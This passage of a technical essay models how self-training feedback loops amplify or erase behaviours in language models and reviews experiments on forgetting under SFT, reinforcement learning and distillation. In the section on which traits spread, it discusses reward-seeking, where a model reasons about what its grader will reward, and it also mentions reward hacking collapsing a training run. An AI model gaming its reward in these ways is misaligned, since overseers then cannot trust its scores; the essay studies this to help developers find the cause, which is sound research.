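Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the behaviour by $w$, and $k$ rounds multiply them by $w^k$. In the earlier arithmetic example, $w=0.8/0.5=1.6$.

Now take a behaviour that starts at 1%, with $w=2$. The table compares one frozen batch of filtered rollouts with batches refreshed every round.

| Rounds | Frozen data | Refreshed data |
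|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 24.4% |
| 7 | 2.0% | 56.4% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 91.2% |

As in the arithmetic example, more epochs don't help the frozen design. If a share $q$ of the data and a share $p$ of the model's outputs show the behaviour, the part of the SFT loss that depends on $p$ is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=q$.

In the refreshed design, the log-odds of the behaviour rise by the same amount every round, but its share of rollouts rises slowly at first and fastest in the middle. Of the 90 percentage points, 58 come between the fourth round and the eighth. A developer who stopped after three rounds would see the behaviour in one rollout in thirteen and might consider it minor.

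### What a frozen dataset can still do

The 2% ceiling depends on maximum-likelihood fitting. Objectives that use rewards or preferences can move a model well beyond the proportions in its data.

With DPO, a modest preference can produce a large shift. Suppose a labeller compares responses that show the behaviour with responses that don't, and prefers those that do two times in three, or 2 to 1. The DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(m_\theta)=2/3$, which means a margin of $m_\theta=\log 2$. The margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so the probability ratio must grow by a factor of $2^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the factor is $2^{10}=1{,}024$. If the change applies equally to every response with the behaviour, their share rises from 1% to 91%, the same share that ten refreshed rounds of filtering reached.

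So a large change in behaviour does not by itself show feedback, since a strong enough objective can also produce one from a single frozen dataset. But a frozen dataset allows direct comparisons only for behaviours it contains. If 1% of responses show a behaviour, about 200 of 10,000 random pairs will have exactly one response that shows it, which is enough to learn from. When a behaviour never appears in the data, there are no such pairs, so the objective has no direct information about whether it is good, although the model may still generalise to it from related responses.

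### When the multiplier changes

Treating $w$ as constant is a simplification. Suppose the developer keeps the best of $N$ responses to each prompt, and a response with the behaviour always beats one without it. The kept response then shows the behaviour with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For a rare behaviour this is about $Np$, so $w$ starts near $N$. With $N=10$, a behaviour that starts in 1% of responses reaches 9.6% after one round, 63% after two and nearly 100% after three. If every round reused the initial model's responses, the rate would stay at 9.6%.

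Reinforcement learning can be slower at the start. Suppose a single parameter $z$ controls the behaviour, with $p=\sigma(z)$, and the behaviour raises the expected reward by $\Delta$. The policy gradient for $z$ is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z}=p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

Here $z$ is the log-odds. Filtering and refitting would raise it by a constant $\log w$ per round. The policy gradient also depends on how often the behaviour appears, and is only a twenty-fifth as large at 1% as at 50%. With small steps of a fixed size, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. Under the odds model with $w=2$, it takes only 1.5 times as long. The original version of GRPO falls between the two because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. If the behaviour alone determines whether a rollout succeeds, it takes about three times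 as long.

The post *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* refers to "rich-get-richer dynamics" in its analysis of how the starting model affects later training. In all these variants, how often the model initially produces a behaviour matters as well as the behaviour's reward, and the model's initial score may not reveal that frequency. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model, describes rewriting the reasoning traces in the SFT data to be more concise and less templated. The new checkpoint scored the same as the old one before reinforcement learning, but its score rose much faster under an identical recipe. The report doesn't establish why, but the rewritten traces may have changed how often the model produced behaviours that later training could build on.

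The filter can change too. Reflection AI collected new human ratings every two weeks on responses from the latest checkpoints. Covering every part of the request mattered most to overall preference for early, weaker checkpoints, but later it mattered less and focus mattered more. In the odds model, the $w$ for thoroughness fell as the checkpoints improved, so thoroughness would grow more slowly. A reward model fitted only to the early ratings would have missed this change. The fresh ratings also guarded against reward hacking, which had made the first version of the training recipe collapse.

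### Competition between behaviours

With more than two behaviours, the share $p_i$ of behaviour $i$ becomes

$$p_i'=\frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}.$$

Biologists call this the replicator equation. A behaviour becomes more common only if its $w_i$ exceeds the current average, and the average rises as successful behaviours spread. A behaviour that starts above average can therefore spread for several rounds and then decline, even though the filter treats it the same way throughout.

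For example, suppose the default behaviour starts at 90% with $w=1$, a good one at 9% with $w=1.5$, and a better one at 1% with $w=2$. The good behaviour rises to 41% by the seventh round, then falls to 32% by the tenth and 11% by the fifteenth, when the better one has reached 89%.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar effect for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. A strategy whose advantage is below a reference level receives a negative incentive, even if it leads to correct answers. The paper calls this "expression pruning" and predicts that correct strategies that are difficult and specific to one field will lose out to ones that are easier to apply widely. Losing a specialised strategy can be harmful because it may be the only one that works on a few hard problems that contribute little to the average.

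### Discovery

Fresh rollouts can also include behaviours that were too rare to appear in the initial data. Suppose a second behaviour occurs in one of every 1,000 rollouts that show the first. The initial model shows the first behaviour in 1% of rollouts, so a batch of 10,000 contains an average of 0.1 cases of the second, and about 90% of batches contain none. After ten rounds, the model shows the first behaviour in 91% of rollouts, and a batch of the same size contains about nine cases of the second. If the filter also favours the second behaviour, further rounds can make it more common too.

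Generating more data could explain only a small part of that advantage. Ten rounds of 10,000 rollouts make 100,000, and that many rollouts from the initial model would contain one case on average. The ten refreshed batches contain about 30, nearly all in the later rounds.

The same process makes other discoveries less likely. A behaviour that occurs in one of every 1,000 rollouts without the first behaviour appears about ten times per batch at first and less than once after ten rounds. The loop explores more around the behaviours it already favours and less elsewhere, so whether refreshing helps discovery depends on whether the useful behaviours occur near the favoured ones.

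### Drift without selection

Shares also change by chance. Suppose there is no filter: each round the model writes 1,000 rollouts and the developer fits the next model to all of them. The expected share stays the same, but the sample rarely contains exactly that share. For a behaviour at 1%, the standard deviation after one round is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01\times0.99}{1000}}\approx0.0031,$$

or about 0.3 percentage points. A frozen dataset has this error too, but only once. With refreshed data, each round's error becomes the next round's starting point, and after ten rounds the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point, as large as the original share.

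In this model, a behaviour that falls to zero can't return. If we treat each occurrence as producing a random number of occurrences in the next round, averaging one, a behaviour that starts at 1% has about an 18% chance of vanishing within ten rounds and more than an 80% chance within a hundred.

Chance also affects favoured behaviours while they are rare. A behaviour that appears once in a large batch has about a 20% chance of dying out before it can spread if $w=2$, and about an 82% chance if $w=1.1$. So two runs with the same settings may end up with different behaviours because one run lost a useful behaviour early by chance. A real language model generalises across examples, so it probably doesn't lose a rare behaviour as abruptly as a model that only copies proportions.

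### Model collapse and the effect of old data

*Model collapse* is the gradual decline of a generative model that trains repeatedly on its own outputs. Shumailov and colleagues highlighted this risk in 2024. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data. In the drift calculation, this information is lost as rare behaviours disappear.

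*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, finds that the collapse no longer occurs if the developer keeps the real data and adds synthetic data to it, instead of replacing one with the other. The drift model shows why. Suppose each round adds 1,000 rollouts to a pool and the next model trains on the whole pool. In round $i$ the new rollouts make up only $1/i$ of the pool, so the variance that they contribute shrinks by a factor of $i^2$. The total variance after $n$ rounds is at most

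$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1000}\Big(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\Big)\le\frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{1000}.$$

For a behaviour that starts in 1% of samples, keeping the data from every round limits the standard deviation of its rate to about 0.4 percentage points, however many rounds follow. If each batch replaces the last, the standard deviation reaches 1 point after ten rounds.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that an accumulating pool can prevent collapse yet contain so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained on the real data alone.

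Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave human filtering of the generated data, as in training from human preferences, to future work, so their result addresses drift but not selection. In the odds model, keeping old data slows selection but doesn't stop it. If the pool holds every filtered batch so far, the behaviour that starts at 1% with $w=2$ reaches only 9.5% after ten rounds, compared with 91% when each new batch replaces the last. It continues to grow because each new batch contains more of the behaviour than the pool does.

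Mixing in a fixed dataset can stop the growth altogether. Let a fraction $\lambda$ of each round's training data be unfiltered rollouts from the initial model, and the rest filtered rollouts from the current one. While the behaviour is rare, each round multiplies the current model's contribution by about $(1-\lambda)w$, so the behaviour takes off only if

$$(1-\lambda)\,w>1.$$

With $w=2$ the threshold is one half. The behaviour settles at 2.7% if fixed data make up 60% of the mixture, at 7.3% if they make up exactly 50%, and at 61% if they make up 20%. A small amount of fixed data therefore offers little protection against strong selection.

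Experiments on image generators agree with this, at least qualitatively. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) retrained a generator for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) on curated images from its own output. The curation favored airplanes most, and their share of the output grew. Adding real data moved the output back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount was not enough when an adversary had manipulated the curation.

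The closest published theory to the odds model may be *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), by Ferbach and colleagues. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) summarises it as finding that curation implicitly optimises a fixed preference and can amplify bias, while real data stabilise the process. The later paper lets preferences change with the model, which alters where the process can settle and adds the risk of *preference drift*, in which people's tastes shift towards what the model already produces. Such drift would make $w$ grow as the behaviour spreads, the opposite of what Reflection AI saw for coverage.

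### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that change their own data. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a forecast that a road will be clear can send drivers onto that road.

Let $\mathcal D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ the model's loss on an example $z$. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

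$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Repeated retraining fits each model to the data produced by the one before:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a stable point with nearly minimal loss. Roughly, the data must not change too much when the model changes. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This also suits language models, since two sets of weights with the same outputs generate the same rollouts. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to any online algorithm whose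 average regret goes to zero, a property that DAgger's guarantee also uses.

Stability is different from good performance. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, deploying it always produces the value $z=0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2-z\theta$. For a given $z$ the loss is lowest at $\theta=z$, so each retraining step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75 and the process converges to 0. But the performative risk is

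$$\tfrac12\theta^2-0.75\,\theta^2=-0.25\,\theta^2,$$

which is highest at 0. Retraining converges to the worst possible model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) identifies a whole range of such cases, in which the data respond strongly enough to reverse the sign of the risk but not strongly enough to prevent convergence.

The odds model also fits this framework, with the filtered rollouts as $\mathcal D(\theta)$ and maximum-likelihood fitting as the retraining step. It has two stable points, $p=0$ and $p=1$. A model at $p=0$ stays there even if the filter strongly prefers the behaviour, because no rollout contains an example to keep. At both points, the model predicts with certainty whether the behaviour will occur, so its loss on that prediction is the lowest possible on its own data. The points differ only in how they respond to disturbances. A single example can start growth away from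 $p=0$ if it doesn't die out by chance, whereas near $p=1$ the filter removes deviations.

A model may stop changing before it has found the best behaviour, because it no longer produces alternatives to select from.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

A learner can change its own data without any incentive to do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by Krueger and colleagues, examines when such an incentive exists and when a learner acts on it. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For instance, a recommender system might improve its accuracy by driving away users whose tastes are hard to predict.

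An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner shows it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. A myopic algorithm, which considers only immediate performance, can hide an incentive to influence later data. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or bad luck. Krueger and colleagues therefore built very simple environments, which they call "unit tests", where they could be confident that a learner would pursue any revealed incentive.

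Filtered self-training is myopic in this sense. A behaviour that makes a rollout slightly less likely to pass the filter has $w$ below 1, so it becomes rarer each round, even if it would make the next round's data much more useful. A behaviour with $w>1$ spreads even if it makes later data worse.

Selection between whole runs could change this. Suppose a developer trains many copies of a model for ten rounds each, then starts the next set of runs from the copy that scores best at the end. That score depends on what happened in every round, so the choice favours models whose early behaviour improved their later data. Selection could then act on the incentive that is hidden at each update, though it would probably be weak with only a few copies to choose from.

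### Which traits spread, and the effect of varied training

The odds model assigns each behaviour a single number, $w$, without explaining where it comes from. For the filter, one can write the change in a trait's share as a covariance. Let $z$ be 1 for rollouts with the trait and 0 for the rest, and let $v$ be the probability that the filter keeps a rollout. Then

$$p'-p=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z,v)}{\mathbb E[v]},$$

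which is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The trait spreads if rollouts that have it pass more often, whether or not the trait is the reason.

In the arithmetic example, suppose that numbered steps appear in 20% of the solutions with a check and 5% of those without, and that numbering has no effect on correctness. About 5.8% of all solutions then have numbered steps. As filtering makes checks more common, this share rises towards 20% and stops there, because once every solution contains a check, numbering is no longer correlated with success. A developer who saw only the increase might conclude that the reward favoured numbering.

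Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. The team describes those pressures quantitatively with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which they verified across training pipelines and models. Developers who know which pressure makes a harmful trait more common could correct the cause instead of penalising the trait wherever it appears.

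The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what its grader will reward, is one such strategy. The odds model shows roughly why. Suppose training lasts 30 rounds, split equally among a number of environments. Each environment has a local strategy that starts at 1% and has $w=2$ but works only there. A general strategy starts at 0.01% and has $w=1.5$, and a round in any environment raises its odds in all of them.

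| Environments | Rounds in each | Final share, local strategy | Final share, general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 15 | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | 10 | 34% | 63% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.4% | 95% |

The general strategy starts out a hundred times rarer than each local strategy, and in every environment it is less effective than the local one. It still becomes more common than they do when training is varied, because it grows in all 30 rounds, while each local strategy grows only in the rounds that use its environment.

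*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, uses a toy model to reach the same hypothesis. In the model, reward-seeking can start out less likely and still dominate if there is enough diversity. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires diversity to increase by roughly the same factor.

The results of both toy models depend on how well learning transfers between environments. If a round in one environment didn't make the general strategy more likely in others, variety would give that strategy no advantage. A commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that generality doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from useful skills, since arithmetic generalises well too. Varied training should therefore favour many abilities that developers want, and its effect on reward-seeking depends on how the starting rate and success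 of reward-seeking compare with those of the other abilities.

In practice, habits learned in one environment sometimes transfer to others where developers don't want them. Reflection AI trained one version of its model on tool-use tasks in which a simulated user left out information, so the model had to ask follow-up questions. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers reduced the problem by adding graders that penalised needless follow-ups and requests for clarification. In the odds model, this corresponds to lowering $w$ for the habit in ordinary conversations.

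## Experiments that change only who generates the data

Several groups have compared SFT on a frozen dataset with reinforcement learning, mostly to study *forgetting*, the loss of performance on earlier tasks that comes from training on a new one. This comparison changes the training objective as well as the source of the data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fresh rollouts. SFT raises the probability of every token in a correct response, while reinforcement learning gives a whole response one score, and most versions also lower the probability of responses that score badly.

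The two methods usually also differ in *learning rate*, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tabulated the learning rates used to train public models that earlier research had used to compare the methods. The median was $5\times10^{-6}$ for the SFT models and $5\times10^{-7}$ for those trained with reinforcement learning or preference methods.

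If the model trained with reinforcement learning forgets less, any of these differences could be the reason. To isolate the effect of the data's source, an experiment has to change the source and keep everything else the same. This is hard because in most methods the text also determines what the model learns to imitate.

### Three sources of responses

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion. They trained each model on one task at a time, which was instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy across the other two tasks, a set of maths problems and two safety tests.

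The responses came from three sources:

- In the arm called SFT, Llama 3.3 70B wrote them.
- In Self-SFT, the initial model wrote five responses per prompt before training began. This is the frozen, self-generated design, also known as rejection sampling fine-tuning.
- In the reinforcement learning arm, the current model wrote five responses per prompt, and GRPO updated the model immediately after each batch.

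Both SFT arms kept only correct responses, and all three arms ran for two epochs. The table gives results for the larger models and includes REINFORCE, a variant of reinforcement learning. Each cell shows the gain on the trained task and then the loss elsewhere, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Trained task | Model | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
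| Instruction following | Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Countdown | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Countdown | Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On instruction following, SFT gained more than GRPO, so some of its extra forgetting could be a result of learning more. That doesn't explain Llama's results on the other two tasks, where GRPO gained more than SFT and lost nothing.

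Chen and colleagues then removed other features of GRPO to see whether forgetting would stay low. GRPO's loss normally includes a KL penalty for moving away from the initial model. Training without it gave a similar balance of gains and forgetting, except with the Llama models on instruction following.

GRPO also scores each response relative to the others in its group, while REINFORCE uses the raw reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE learns only from correct responses. It also caused little forgetting. On Countdown this is weak evidence, because Llama gained only 7.5 points and had less opportunity to forget. The MMLU result is better evidence, because Llama gained 8.6 points with REINFORCE and lost nothing, while with SFT it gained 11.1 and lost 38.5.

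Models still forgot when trained on a fixed set of their own responses (Self-SFT). When the 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MMLU, Self-SFT lowered its performance on other tasks by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 for SFT on the 70B model's responses and 0.3 for GRPO. Across the two small models and three tasks, Self-SFT caused more forgetting than SFT in three of the six cases.

Refreshing the data once per epoch made a large difference. In Iterative-SFT, the current Qwen model generated a new dataset at the start of each epoch and was trained on the correct responses. When the task was instruction following or MMLU, Iterative-SFT matched or exceeded SFT's accuracy on that task, with mild forgetting or none.

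However, the refreshed arm ran until it matched SFT's accuracy, while the frozen arms stopped after two epochs. The extra rounds could explain its accuracy but are less likely to explain its better retention, since more training on a new task usually causes more forgetting. A cleaner control would have drawn new responses from the *initial* model in every round, so that both arms had the same amount of new text and differed only in the policy that generated it.

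Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ for the small models and $5\times10^{-6}$ for the large ones. When they tried Self-SFT at a lower rate of $10^{-5}$, the model forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the trained task, even after ten epochs. They concluded that SFT has to trade accuracy on the trained task against forgetting. Testing one lower rate is weak evidence for that conclusion, and later work has challenged it.

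### A simulation with two peaks

Reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, which may seem odd. SFT minimises forward KL, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL. Reverse KL penalises a model less for leaving out part of the target, so one would expect reinforcement learning to lose old abilities more easily.

Chen and colleagues examined this with a one-dimensional simulation in which the target distribution has a large peak for old knowledge and a small one for the new task. A policy with a single bell curve has to move away from the old peak to reach the new one. By the time it covered 90% more of the new peak, it had lost 64% of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 70% under reverse KL. A policy with two bell curves can move one and leave the other in place. This policy lost 12% of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and kept it largely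 intact under reverse KL. Language models have many separate abilities, so the two-curve policy is probably the better analogy.

The simulation is limited as an explanation because the forward-KL run that reached the new peak used a learning rate 15 times that of the reverse-KL run. At the lower rate, forward KL failed to learn the new task. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) also objects that this kind of comparison gives the two objectives different targets. Forward KL fits data from the new peak only, whereas reverse KL fits a mixture that includes the old behaviour, so the reverse-KL objective rewards a policy for keeping the old peak. Reverse KL's advantage also shrank when the new peak was further from where the policy's second curve started, because it began to forget too.

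### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a single quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of training method. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Because one badly chosen setting could distort the comparison, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention each method achieved at each level of new-task performance. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept their earlier abilities nearly unchanged, while those trained with SFT lost more as they improved on the new task. On maths, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of earlier abilities.

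The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the *new* task:

$$\mathbb E_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\parallel\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

A developer can measure the KL divergence without any data from the earlier tasks. To test how well it predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a problem small enough that they could train networks on it to convergence hundreds of times. A network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on a second task, classifying pictures of clothing. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights explained between 34% and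 58%, depending on the measure. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

Why would reinforcement learning stay closer to the starting model? Suppose $S$ is the set of correct responses to a prompt, and $\pi(S)$ the probability that the current policy gives one of them. Keeping only the policy's correct responses produces the distribution

$$q(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(S)}\quad\text{for }y\in S,\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(q\parallel\pi)=-\log\pi(S).$$

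The filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from $\pi$ of any distribution that is always correct. For example, suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Keeping only its correct responses gives A 75% of the time and B 25%, with a divergence of 0.92 from the model. A teacher that always answers B is just as accurate, but its divergence is 2.30. SFT on the teacher's text therefore shifts the model towards B with no gain in accuracy over SFT on the filtered responses.

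Policy-gradient training amounts to repeating this filtering and refitting in small steps. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, it converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting point. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result. The theorem also defines closeness using the opposite direction of KL from the one that best predicted forgetting, though both directions predicted it well in the digit task.

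If forgetting depends on how far a model moves from its starting point, a fixed dataset that keeps the model close should work as well as reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by computing, for every digit image, the always-correct label distribution nearest to the starting model. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on data from a model that had already finished reinforcement learning matched that model on both tasks. Good retention in the digit task therefore required neither fresh data nor reinforcement learning.

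Another experiment compared four objectives on the science questions to separate the effect of on-policy data from that of learning from wrong answers. GRPO uses both correct and wrong responses from the current model, while 1–0 Reinforce, a simpler variant, uses only the correct ones. SFT learns only from correct outside responses, and SimPO, a preference method related to DPO, learns from both correct and wrong outside responses. 1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT, so learning from wrong answers seems to matter little here. But the two on-policy methods also trained towards text much closer to the model's own, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of that closeness.

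### Where the distance law fails

Chen and colleagues checked the law on their two small models. GRPO had the smallest divergences and the smallest losses, as the law predicts. The pattern was less regular among the SFT arms. When the small Qwen model trained on MMLU, Self-SFT had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while SFT had a divergence of 9.2 and lost 11.9. The small Llama model diverged more under GRPO on Countdown (70.6) than under SFT on instruction following (61.1), yet it lost nothing under GRPO and 26.2 points under SFT.

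Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variance, far less than the 71% in *RL's Razor*. Pooling the results may explain part of the difference, because divergences reached the hundreds on Countdown but stayed below 50 on MMLU, and the law can hold with a different curve for each new task. Pooling can't explain the reversal on MMLU, because that comparison used the same model and task.

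The Self-SFT result is also hard to explain with the theory behind the law. Self-SFT trains on the initial model's own correct responses, which follow the always-correct distribution closest to that model. The ideal labels in the digit task were made the same way, by restricting the initial model's probabilities to correct answers and rescaling them. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, but Self-SFT in language models caused far more.

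The most likely explanation is that Self-SFT did not converge to the distribution its data came from. Five samples per prompt represent that distribution only roughly, and a model can fit those particular responses much more closely than the distribution itself. Large training steps can also disrupt other abilities. The digit experiments covered 15 learning rates and reported the best trade-offs, whereas Self-SFT ran mostly at one rate, so the learning rate is an obvious possible cause.

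### Varying the source, the KL direction and the learning rate separately

Piskorz and colleagues avoided the problems of comparing SFT with reinforcement learning by using distillation in every arm, since a teacher can score rollouts from any source. This let them independently vary the source of the rollouts, the loss (forward or reverse KL), and the learning rate ($10^{-5}$ or $5\times10^{-5}$).

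The main experiments distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into a 1-billion-parameter student, with separate teachers for medical questions, science questions and Countdown. Every arm ran for 150 updates of 32 rollouts each, with three random seeds. The team repeated the main comparisons with Qwen models.

In the off-policy arm, the teacher stayed fixed but generated new rollouts throughout training, so the dataset was not strictly frozen. This probably made little difference, because each run used 4,800 rollouts for between 2,674 and 4,748 prompts, and few prompts came up more than two or three times.

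The best average accuracy was 72% with student rollouts and 73% with teacher rollouts. The direction of the KL mattered more. With forward KL, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% for both sources and both learning rates. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%.

Forgetting depended mostly on the learning rate, and the source of the rollouts made only a modest difference. Average performance on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. With forward KL, the lower rate avoided most of the forgetting without reducing accuracy on the trained task. On Countdown, where the team tried more rates, student rollouts led to slightly more forgetting than teacher rollouts in nearly every matched comparison.

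The gradients help explain why reverse KL depends so much on the source. Let $z_v$ be the student's score for token $v$ before the scores become probabilities. The two losses change with $z_v$ as follows:

$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{forward}}}{\partial z_v}=\pi_\theta(v)-q(v),\qquad \frac{\partial D_{\text{reverse}}}{\partial z_v}=\pi_\theta(v)\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{q(v)}-D_{\text{reverse}}\Big].$$

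Suppose there are only two tokens, and the teacher assigns one of them a probability of 90% while the student assigns it 0.1%. The size of the forward-KL gradient for that token is 0.899. The reverse-KL gradient is about a hundred times smaller, at 0.009, because it is scaled by the student's tiny probability. Training on teacher text puts the student in many positions like this one, where reverse KL provides little correction. Conversely, when the student assigns a high probability to a token that the teacher gives almost none, the reverse-KL gradient can become very large and destabilise training.

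To check this, Piskorz and colleagues generated rollouts from a blend of the two models. A setting $\lambda$ moves the blend from the teacher ($\lambda=-1$) to the student ($\lambda=1$) and beyond in both directions:

$$\pi_\lambda(v)\propto \pi_\theta(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\,q(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2}.$$

At the lower learning rate, accuracy on Countdown with forward KL stayed above 80% across the whole range of $\lambda$ and varied by 5.2 points. Reverse KL did well when most rollouts came from the student and badly when most came from the teacher. For the Llama student, forgetting changed little with $\lambda$. For the Qwen student at the higher learning rate, forgetting generally got worse as the mix moved from mostly teacher rollouts towards more student rollouts.

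### Where on-policy data did help

Student rollouts had a clear advantage on harder problems. Piskorz and colleagues trained students on Countdown puzzles with three numbers and tested them on puzzles with four. At the lower learning rate, more on-policy training data raised accuracy by 10 to 15%, with both forward and reverse KL. This fits the idea that a student benefits from feedback in the states it reaches itself, since a harder puzzle gives it more chances to make mistakes.

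The advantage did not reliably last. After distillation, each student went through 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles. The highest final scores came from students distilled on teacher rollouts, though some of these students had started near zero. Students distilled with reverse KL at the lower rate improved quickly and then collapsed. Choosing the students that scored best right after distillation would have meant choosing worse starting points for reinforcement learning.

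The source of the data also affected habits unrelated to accuracy. In a separate test, only the teacher received instructions to reason in Spanish. Nearly every student switched to Spanish, except those trained with reverse KL on their own rollouts. This is probably because the teacher still gave reasonable probability to English continuations of the student's English text, so the student could keep reverse KL low without switching. The result is preliminary because each condition had only one run, but it shows that two designs with similar accuracy can pass on different behaviour.

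These findings are limited to students with at most 1.5 billion parameters. In the main Llama experiments, the teachers' responses averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to compound. In a further test on maths problems, with teacher responses averaging 622 tokens, the combination of student rollouts, reverse KL and the lower learning rate reached the highest accuracy. Those results come from the best checkpoint of a single run per condition, so the advantage is only suggestive, though it is in the direction that the theory of compounding error would predict. The learning rate still accounted for most of the forgetting in that test.

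### Retuning SFT

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) applied the learning-rate explanation to the earlier results. They reran the case in which Chen and colleagues had found the most SFT forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. Settings like the original ones produced similar forgetting. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO's accuracy on MMLU and showed essentially no loss elsewhere. The settings that worked generally used a lower learning rate and smaller batches, which allow more steps per epoch. In a tool-use task, such settings lowered accuracy on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on earlier tasks.

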